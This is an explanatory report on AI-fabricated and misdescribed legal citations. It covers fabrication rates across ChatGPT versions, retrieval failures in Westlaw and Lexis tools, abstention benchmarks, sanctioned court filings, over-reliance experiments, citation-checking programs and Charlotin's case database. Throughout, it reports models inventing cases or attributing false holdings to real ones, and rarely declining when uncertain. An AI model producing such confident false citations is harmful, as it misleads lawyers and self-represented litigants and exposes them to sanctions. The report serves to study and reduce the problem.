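Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, covering late 2023 to late 2025. Each had been the default in the free browser version of ChatGPT, which many self-represented litigants and some lawyers probably use.

The researchers started with real court filings that contained fabricated citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced them. In one example, a plaintiff objects to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she pay the court's filing fees. The prompt lists facts about her household finances and includes an instruction to cite relevant cases.

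The models wrote more than 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once. Liu and colleagues looked them up in CourtListener and Westlaw, and counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or the name did not match.

| Model | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 15 citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 99% |
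| GPT-4o, best release (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the fabrication rates. If each citation independently has the same chance p of being fabricated, the chance that all 15 are real is (1 − p)¹⁵, so the chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

Language models fabricate citations less often than they did in 2023, but the rate has not fallen steadily from one version to the next. GPT-5.1 fabricated citations at about a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate, but at five times the rate of the best GPT-4o release. Liu and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data and found that chance was unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o (p = 0.001).

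Fabrications in the same brief probably aren't independent. A model that has stored little about a subject may get several citations wrong, and an invented case can lead to others that support it, as Varghese led to Zicherman and Miller in the Mata brief. Clustering puts the same number of fabrications into fewer briefs, so the figures of 17% and 64% are probably too high for a brief of that length. For example, if GPT-5.1 fabricated 33% of citations in one brief out of five and none in the rest, its average rate would still be about 6.6%, but only about 20% of briefs would contain fabrications, with about five in each.

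Newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, which raises the risk of fabrication in each document again. If 1.23% of citations are fabricated, doubling the number of citations from 15 to 30 raises the chance of at least one fabrication from 17% to 31%.

Newer models also cite less familiar cases. The median case in GPT-3.5's documents had more than 500 citations from other sources, while the lowest median for a GPT-4o model was 105. A less famous case may fit a client's facts better, but it is harder to check and more likely to be missing from free archives. The GPT-4o models cited the least familiar cases but had the lowest fabrication rates, so obscurity alone doesn't explain those rates.

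The experiment counts only the plainest errors. It treats altered quotations, wrong page numbers and real cases that do not support the argument as correct, so the share of citations with some fault must be at least as high as the table shows, and probably higher. But prompts based on filings that went wrong may be harder than a typical request. The experiment also ends with GPT-5.1, and because it compares model versions, it can't show how much web search reduces fabrication.

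### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The model then predicts each token from the question and the documents together. If the retrieved text includes the heading "Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., 995 F.2d 348", the model can copy the page number instead of guessing it. But it still writes its own summary of what the court decided, which can be wrong.

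Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, explain why this technique, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is harder to apply in law than in many other fields. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's article in the online legal research journal LLRX, reproduces several of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in commercial tools.

The process starts with the user's query, which software often converts into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If the query rests on a false assumption, so does the search. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It responded with Luther v. Locke, a real 2010 decision written by a different judge.

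The system then searches a database for documents that resemble the query. A common measure is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the query, q, and that of a document, d:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts are by this measure. But a similarly worded text may be legally irrelevant. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. If no court has settled a question, the database may not contain an answer.

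Next, the system selects which results to give the model. A close match may come from the wrong state or predate a change in the law. Lexis+ AI, for example, applied Planned Parenthood v. Casey's "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had overruled that decision in 2022.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and it can misread the documents or rely on its training instead. If a general rule appeared often in its training data, the model may state that rule even when a retrieved document describes an exception. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called Arturo D. as current law while citing the decision that overruled it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a question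 of federal law, which no state court can do.

Outsiders can't be certain which step caused each error, because the companies don't let them inspect their systems. Some answers also fail at more than one step, such as the Wilgarten answer, which Magesh and colleagues attribute to both poor retrieval and faulty writing.

### Tests of legal research products

The main earlier measurement comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tested general-purpose models on questions about American law. According to Magesh and colleagues' summary of the results, the models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries on average.

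In one of the tasks, a model had to state a case's main holding, the point of law the court decided, given the case's reference and year. Liu and colleagues later selected 300 of these answers, each about a different case, checked them in Westlaw, and found only 42 free of hallucination. The original labels had depended on whether two model outputs agreed, and 115 of the 300 had passed that test. At least 73 answers were therefore consistent but wrong, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is true.

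Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered their study design in advance. In 2024, they ran the queries on three commercial research tools and on GPT-4, then read the answers themselves. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal, did not address the question, or made correct claims without citing sources.

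| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

The last column, the "Incomplete" figures for the first two products, and the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the other published figures. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) gives a slightly higher hallucination rate for Westlaw, more than 34%, in its summary of the preprint.

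Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of queries, but Lexis+ AI usually gave an accurate answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer less than 40% of the time, and more than 40% of those answers contained a hallucination. A low overall hallucination rate can therefore make a tool look reliable even when it often fails to give a complete answer.

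All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4. But their rates are not comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of citations that were fabricated. Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers and included any false statement of law, so an answer that cites only real cases can still count as hallucinated.

### The vendors' claims and replies

Before the study, the companies made strong claims about retrieval. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, claimed its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for such claims.

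Critics objected to the study's first version because it compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which many saw as a different kind of product. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, the researchers responded on 30 May 2024 with an update that added Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters' flagship tool. That tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

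Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis had released a second version of its tool after the researchers finished testing in April 2024. The company said it promised linked citations free of hallucination, "not perfection". The citation to Luther v. Locke meets that promise because it links to a real case, although the answer based on it is false.

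LLRX cautions against applying the 2024 results to current products. The study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. But LLRX quotes another legal blog's complaint that the vendors responded with unpublished internal data. Without independent tests of the newer products, lawyers don't know whether error rates have fallen.

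### Real cases with false descriptions

In United States v. Farris, decided on 3 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that the office of a lawyer named Howe had prepared with the AI tool CoCounsel. The cases in the brief were real, but it contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments, LLRX reports. The court held that citing real cases "does not absolve" Howe, who had left staff to supervise the AI-generated work.

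LLRX infers that the office used CoCounsel after August 2025, which would make it a newer product than any in the Stanford study. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions a similar case, Mercante v. Tarzia. On 2 October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. These cases show that errors from specialist tools reach courts, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sound briefs lawyers have prepared with the same tools.

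Demir also cites a public database in which 933 of 2,203 court matters, about 42%, involve a real authority cited for a point it does not support. Many of those filings may have come from general chatbots rather than legal research products, and the same filing can also contain invented cases.

The clearest measurement of this kind of error comes from Colombia, whose civil-law system relies heavily on numbered codes and statutes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. They used GPT-5.4 to classify each legal source that the models cited by number in their answers to a set of 350 questions. Of the 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named a source that did not exist.

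GPT-5.4 cited the right source 90.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B. Amazon's Nova Lite had the highest rate of invented sources, at 5.8%.

GPT-5.4 graded its own answers as well as the other models', so the researchers had a legal expert and two students check a sample. These reviewers agreed with the grader's warnings about wrong or invented citations in 91% of cases, and the grader had not flagged any citation they considered sound. When scoring general quality, GPT-5.4 was harsher on its own answers than on the other models' answers on average.

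The low share of invented sources may partly reflect how statutes are numbered. Articles in a code run in sequence, so a guessed number within the right range will usually match a real article. A guessed page in an American law reporter usually falls in the middle of an unrelated case, and Liu and colleagues would count that citation as fabricated. The Colombian benchmark measured each model only once, so it cannot show that misdescribed sources have replaced invented ones over time, but it does show that checking whether a source exists would miss nearly all the bad citations in these answers.

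The models had some of their greatest difficulty with exact references. They scored lowest on average when asked which judge had written a 2025 ruling, and in four of the ten hardest questions they were asked for particular articles of a 2022 law on conciliation. A user could find such answers directly with a database search. The ruling may also have been too recent to appear in the models' training text, which would make the test harder than ordinary use with search.

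Asking several models is a poor substitute for looking up the source. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If a lawyer asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer, it may therefore repeat the same mistake.

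These results include some strong models from 2026, but the researchers deliberately excluded live search. With search, GPT-5.4 might well cite the right source more than 90.3% of the time. The Colombian benchmark does not measure the effect of adding search, and the tests of legal research products predate GPT-5.4.

### Asking for a case the model cannot supply

When a model can't recall or find a suitable authority, it should decline to cite one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without retrieval on questions drawn from 1,000 American court opinions. In one example, a lawyer wants cases to support a passenger in a car that New Jersey police searched without a warrant. The correct answers are the authorities the court cited in its opinion.

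The test combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list) with recall (the share of the court's list that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a court cited 13 authorities and a model names four cases, only one of which is on the court's list, the model's precision is 25% and its recall is about 8%, for a combined score of about 12 out of 100. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged only 6.80. It scored 6.35 when given part of the list and asked for the rest.

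The benchmark counts a real and relevant case as wrong if the court did not cite it, so these scores do not mean that 93% of the citations were invented. The usual limit of 400 tokens per answer also left little room for long lists. Chen and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of recovering particular authorities, not of legal research in general.

They also measured the share of failed answers, those scoring 40 or less, that named a specific case or citation instead of declining. This share was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5 mini. The measure covers this task, the list-completion task and one in which the model identifies a case from its facts. The instructions told the models to act as legal research experts and list the cases directly, which may have discouraged them from declining.

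Chen and colleagues then told three small models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. The share of failures that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. The number of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

Chen and colleagues also report that models are better at judging citations than at producing them. Their scoring makes this hard to confirm for citation errors, because a model that always claimed to see an error but never corrected it would score 40 on that task, and 20 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 59.

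### Choosing among near misses

A search that misses the right case will often return similar ones. Demir simulated this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose the holding for which the court cited it. Demir added the option "none of these" and, for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

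The test covered six inexpensive text-writing models, most of them from 2026, and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a correct holding was present |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
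| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong holding less often than the company's older GPT-4o-mini, but still did so in two thirds of the passages where it should have declined. Claude Haiku 5.5 did little better than GPT-4o-mini. In one passage about a court's power to grant a remedy, all six text-writing models chose the replacement holding, which also discussed remedies but came from another case.

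The test made it easy for models to decline by always listing "none of these" as an option, though it didn't tell them when to choose it. Lawyers asking for supporting cases usually don't offer that option. Demir ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, so larger models with more time to reason might do better. But he also cites *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

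Combining two models reduced errors but led to more unnecessary checking by people. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding in 18.4% of a held-out set of passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the error rate fell to 9.4%. The share of passages sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. If a wrong citation is k times as bad, the total harm per 100 passages, measured in unnecessary checks, is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The pair does less harm whenever k is above about 1.1. In legal work k is likely to be far higher, because an unnecessary check takes a lawyer a few minutes, while a wrong citation in a signed brief can lead to a sanction.

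## Why false citations pass the check before filing

Despite the risk of sanctions, lawyers still file briefs with cases that nobody has looked up. One reason is that a complete check takes much longer than a lookup and can use up much of the time AI saves. Another is that people tend to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, even when a correction is easy to find.

### What a check involves

Liu and colleagues point out that the parts of a citation need separate checks. The times below are illustrative assumptions for a lawyer who subscribes to a commercial database.

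| Step | Errors it can catch | Time per citation | Time for 15 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the decision by its reference and match the name, court and year | Non-existent cases and mismatched names | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Turn to the cited page and compare any quotation | Wrong page numbers and misquotations | 3 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Read enough of the opinion to judge whether it supports the claim | Misrepresented content | 15 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |

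That makes five hours for the whole brief, before the lawyer has checked whether later courts overruled any of the decisions.

Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* claims that professional AI tools can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year. The company sells such tools, so the figure is probably generous. It comes to five hours a week over a 48-week year, so on these assumptions a complete check of one brief would take as long as the tools save in a week.

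Controlled studies also find that some forms of AI assistance save time on legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 study by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 59 law students completed drafting assignments much more efficiently with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. When Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time. A tool that marks the relevant passage in a real opinion might therefore shorten the slowest step of a citation check.

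Before chatbots, lawyers did much of their citation checking during research. A lawyer who found a case in a database and read it before citing it knew that it existed and roughly what it said. A chatbot supplies citations to cases the lawyer hasn't read, so checking them becomes a separate job at the end, when the brief already looks finished.

The lookup alone is worth doing under almost any assumptions. With the best GPT-4o release, a brief with 15 citations has up to about a 17% chance of containing a fabricated one. At 17%, half an hour of lookups saves time if filing a fabrication creates, on average, more than about three hours of work for the lawyer (0.5 ÷ 0.17). At 5%, the threshold would be ten hours, which a lawyer could easily spend responding to a judge's order and preparing for a hearing.

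### What lawyers told the courts

In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected explanations that lawyers gave after courts or opponents questioned their filings. The reporters obtained court records for dozens of such cases from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. One lawyer blamed malware for changing his citations. The lawyers had reason to minimise their own fault, so their accounts are better evidence of how a draft moved through an office than of what anyone believed.

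404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. A Florida lawyer who took on an appeal for free, with no experience in appeals, paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read and filed the draft without looking at the cases it cited. In Arizona, a hired writer prepared a brief in which most of the authorities were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. The lawyer responsible said that he and a supervising attorney had relied on the writer's "professionalism and prior performance". When several people work on a brief, each can assume that another has checked the citations, as LoDuca did when he signed Schwartz's brief in Mata.

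Deadlines often made this worse. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief gave the drafting to a paralegal and said he had no time to review the result carefully. Lawyers in Michigan had a checking procedure but made mistakes following it as they worked toward a midnight deadline. Their internet connection failed while they were assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits, and they missed incorrect text that AI had added in parentheses after five cases.

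Good experience with a tool can also make checking seem unnecessary. A lawyer in Washington, D.C., had used an AI product from Lexis since the previous summer and "never had a problem" with it. He did not follow the product's warning to double-check citations, and his brief included a case that did not exist. Someone who finds the first fifty citations correct has some reason to relax, but a model that fabricates 1.23% of its citations will produce fifty correct ones in a row more than half the time.

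Some lawyers believed a second tool had checked the citations. A Louisiana lawyer told the court she had verified a colleague's citations with Westlaw Precision and had not realised that it included AI-assisted research. She blamed the tool but could not produce a research history showing what it had returned. A second tool provides an independent check only if it retrieves the decision itself. Neither ChatGPT in Mata nor the models in the Colombian benchmark did so.

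Other lawyers said they had not known that AI invents cases. An appeals court fined one of them, a California lawyer, $10,000 in September 2025 over a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. Ignorance was a weak excuse by then. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has continued despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Carla Wale, a law library director, says in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that she is surprised people still do this after so much news coverage.

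Fortune (2025) argues that such cases are outliers among lawyers who use AI. That may well be true, since courts have no reason to ask how a lawyer wrote a brief that was properly checked. The explanations show how checks fail, but they don't measure how often this happens.

A Texas lawyer whose law clerk had used AI now requires his staff to give him a printout of every case cited in a draft, with the relevant passage marked. This is a sensible remedy because someone has to find each decision, and he can compare the passage with the claim in a few minutes. The printout must come from a legal database, however, because ChatGPT can also fabricate the text of a case, as it did for Schwartz.

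### Experiments on over-reliance

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept an AI system's wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied it using reasoning puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a ChatGPT assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

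In one experiment, people solving puzzles alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% against 74.6%) but solved fewer puzzles overall. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people who weren't. This suggests that a deadline may keep people from correcting an error more than it makes them trust the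 answer.

In the third experiment, money and feedback helped participants reject wrong advice. Those who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right, rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the others. Lawyers have much more at stake, but they rarely get such quick feedback. If no one notices a false citation, the lawyer who skipped the check doesn't find out about the mistake.

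The puzzles measured whether people thought an answer through, but checking a citation means looking something up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested something closer to this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the answers were correct. People could click a button next to the chatbot to search the web for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

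Checking depended more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less, and whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to how much people checked. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

Checking did not always help, either. People who visited more ordinary web pages did not tend to score better. Those who consulted another AI source did score better overall, but not significantly so when the first chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person. Looking up a case in a good legal database gives a much clearer answer.

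Citations themselves can increase trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate its answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group, and some people got random links taken from other participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

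Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They had little at stake, and the data date from March 2024, so the rate for lawyers could be quite different. But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a larger experiment with a representative American sample, also found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or hallucinated.

Trusting a properly formatted citation made more sense before language models. Writing a complete one, with a volume, page and pincite, usually required opening the decision, so correct form was some evidence of care. A language model can produce the same form without consulting any decision.

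*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested an assistant that reliably helped people answer questions about videos for two rounds, then silently switched to wrong answers in the third and last. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, while confidence stayed relatively stable. The experiment does not show how much the earlier correct answers contributed to this.

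Expertise only partly protects people from AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople judged tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the laypeople 75.5%. None of these experiments tested lawyers checking citations, but together they make the lawyers' explanations easier to believe, because they suggest that a person can know a chatbot makes mistakes and still accept a particular one.

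### People without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants have more to gain from AI than lawyers do, since many of them have no other help with drafting. Liu and colleagues cite In re Bryant, a 2025 case in which a federal bankruptcy court recognised this benefit. Self-represented litigants are also usually the least able to check what AI gives them. Courts in Colorado and Washington State have observed that these litigants often do not know AI can invent cases, and the warnings that bar associations and judges issue to lawyers may never reach them.

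They also lack access to the databases that would settle whether a citation is real. Commercial providers may charge up to $100 for a single search, and PACER, the federal courts' system for case records, charges by the page. The plaintiff in Liu and colleagues' example prompt, who was objecting to a filing fee, could hardly have afforded to check fifteen citations.

A free search on CourtListener helps, but a case that doesn't turn up may still be real. Suppose that CourtListener lacks 10% of the real cases GPT-5.1 cites, as it did for the older appeal briefs, and that 6.57% of the model's citations are fabricated. Out of 100 citations, about 93 are real, and nine or ten of those will fail the search along with the six or seven fabrications. Only about 40% of the citations that fail are therefore fabricated. A litigant can still protect herself by leaving out every case she can't find, though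 she will lose some real precedents.

This precaution does not catch misrepresentations of what an opinion says. To catch those, she would have to read the opinion, which was the part of the work she was least prepared for when she turned to the chatbot.

Court judgments are much easier to access in Canada. CanLII, a non-profit database supported by the country's law societies, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage after 2001. In a 2025 decision, an Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues warn that if American courts keep raising penalties without improving access, litigants may give up on AI, or find that hiring a lawyer is cheaper and less risky.

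### Whether better models make checking less necessary

If models made far fewer errors, fewer false citations might reach the courts even if people checked less. The size of the improvement depends on both changes. If e is the share of citations that are false and c is the share of users who check, then

unchecked false citations = e × (1 − c)

The figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a check catches every error and that users who check receive as many errors as users who do not.

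| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that are false | 10% | 1% |
| Share of users who check | 90% | 40% |
| False citations per 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Unchecked false citations per 1,000 | 10 | 6 |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that pass unchecked falls by only 40%, from 15 to 9 in 100 briefs. If the model also cites 30 cases per brief instead of 15, that number rises to 18. The doubling is an assumption, though newer ChatGPT models do cite more cases.

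The claim that people check less as models improve is also an assumption. It is plausible, because Yazan and colleagues found that regular chatbot users tended to trust chatbots more and that people with more trust checked less. But their chatbot was wrong half the time for every participant, and Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time on average, so neither experiment can show how checking changes as models improve.

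In this example, even if nobody checked the better model's citations, only 10 in 1,000 would be false and unchecked, the same rate as before. The total number of unchecked false citations would then rise only if people filed more AI-written citations, which seems likely as drafting gets cheaper.

### Programs that check citations

Software could do some of the work that people skip. To test checking programs, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are the model-written case holdings that they had checked in Westlaw. They tested the programs on 390 of the excerpts.

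Their own program lets a model choose its next action, such as looking up a reference in CourtListener, searching the web or reading part of an opinion. After each action, the model updates a record that marks each citation, quotation and claim as correct, false or undecided. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 averaged 15.3, although the median excerpt has only two citations.

In the table, recall is the share of errors found, and precision is the share of warnings that were right. The last two columns are calculated from recall and precision.

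| Program | Recall | Precision | F1 | Errors missed per 100 | False alarms per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 16 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% | 33 | 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 37 | 20 |

With search, GPT-5 found many more errors but raised somewhat more false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made program for running its models with tools, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer checking her own brief might prefer GPT-5, since she can dismiss a false alarm by opening the case. A court considering a penalty would need to confirm every warning from either program.

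About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. Fewer are false in ordinary briefs, so false alarms would probably outnumber correct warnings by a wider margin there. If one citation in twenty were false and the GPT-5 program flagged sound and false passages at the same rates as in the test, its precision would fall from 41% to about 10%. With nine out of ten warnings wrong, a busy lawyer might start ignoring them.

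Closed databases cause some of these false alarms. The test excerpts contain 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, many of them with Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these correct citations as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. Weaker models seem to treat a missing record as proof that a case does not exist.

GPT-5 often kept looking when a database had no record of a citation. For example, CourtListener had no record of "2006 WL 644442", the reference for Walters v. Benedict College, so GPT-5 searched the web and found another federal court document that cited the same case and number. It correctly concluded that the citation was real. Claude Code often searched for the text of the opinion instead, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its database number is correct.

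Page numbers are harder to check because the official ones come from commercial publishers' formatting. About a fifth of the opinions the programs retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law. A checker built on a commercial database could avoid many of these gaps, but self-represented litigants would again have to pay for it.

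Better access would not fix everything. In the categories the researchers examined, more than a third of the errors GPT-5 missed were missed because it ran out of steps. It repeated a lookup in about 40% of excerpts. Full briefs would make this worse, since the longest one Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

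## How many cases there are and what the counts measure

Several researchers count the court decisions that mention a false citation. The largest count had passed 2,200 by October 2026. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed or mentioned.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches law in Paris, told his students that AI invents cases, but he had no figures to show how big the problem was. So he began collecting decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from courts around the world and records who used AI, which tool they used and what kinds of error the court found.

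Other writers have noted the total at various times. The earliest figure below is from Willison's blog post, also called *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and the next two are from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The late December figure is from Bloomberg Government, and the May figure is from the database itself. The June figure is from an agency report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The 10 October figure is from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, and the last is from Demir.

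| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| June 2026 | 1,600 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |

In 2023 Willison expected the publicity around Mata v. Avianca to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later he called that assumption naive. Of the 116 decisions he found in the database, 20 dated from the month he wrote this.

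The database grew faster during 2025 and then settled at a steady pace. Charlotin added an average of 2.8 decisions a day between 9 June and 16 December 2025, then about 5.0 a day until 17 May 2026 and the same from then until 10 October. The number of such decisions courts issue each day may have stopped rising, or Charlotin, who also has a teaching job, may have reached the limit of what one person can process. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, he told Bloomberg that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

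Totals for past years also keep changing. Of the 2,203 matters Demir reports, 1,264 date from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The database had only 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin has since added about 227 older decisions, nearly a third more. A few of these probably came out in the last days of December, but most must be decisions he had missed. The 2026 figure will probably rise in the same way, and comparisons made before then will understate the growth.

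### What counts as a case

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. A false citation that no judge mentions does not qualify, and an opponent's accusation is not enough on its own. He makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and calls these a "judgment call".

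Each entry represents one decision, so a brief with one invented case counts the same as a brief with ten. The single entry for Mata lists 18 errors: ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. It is dated to Castel's ruling, nearly four months after the lawyers filed the brief. One lawsuit can also produce several entries if the same party makes such errors again.

Counting errors instead of decisions gives a different breakdown of what goes wrong. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 recorded errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations. The share for misrepresentation is lower than the 42% of matters Demir reports, partly because one filing can contain several kinds of error.

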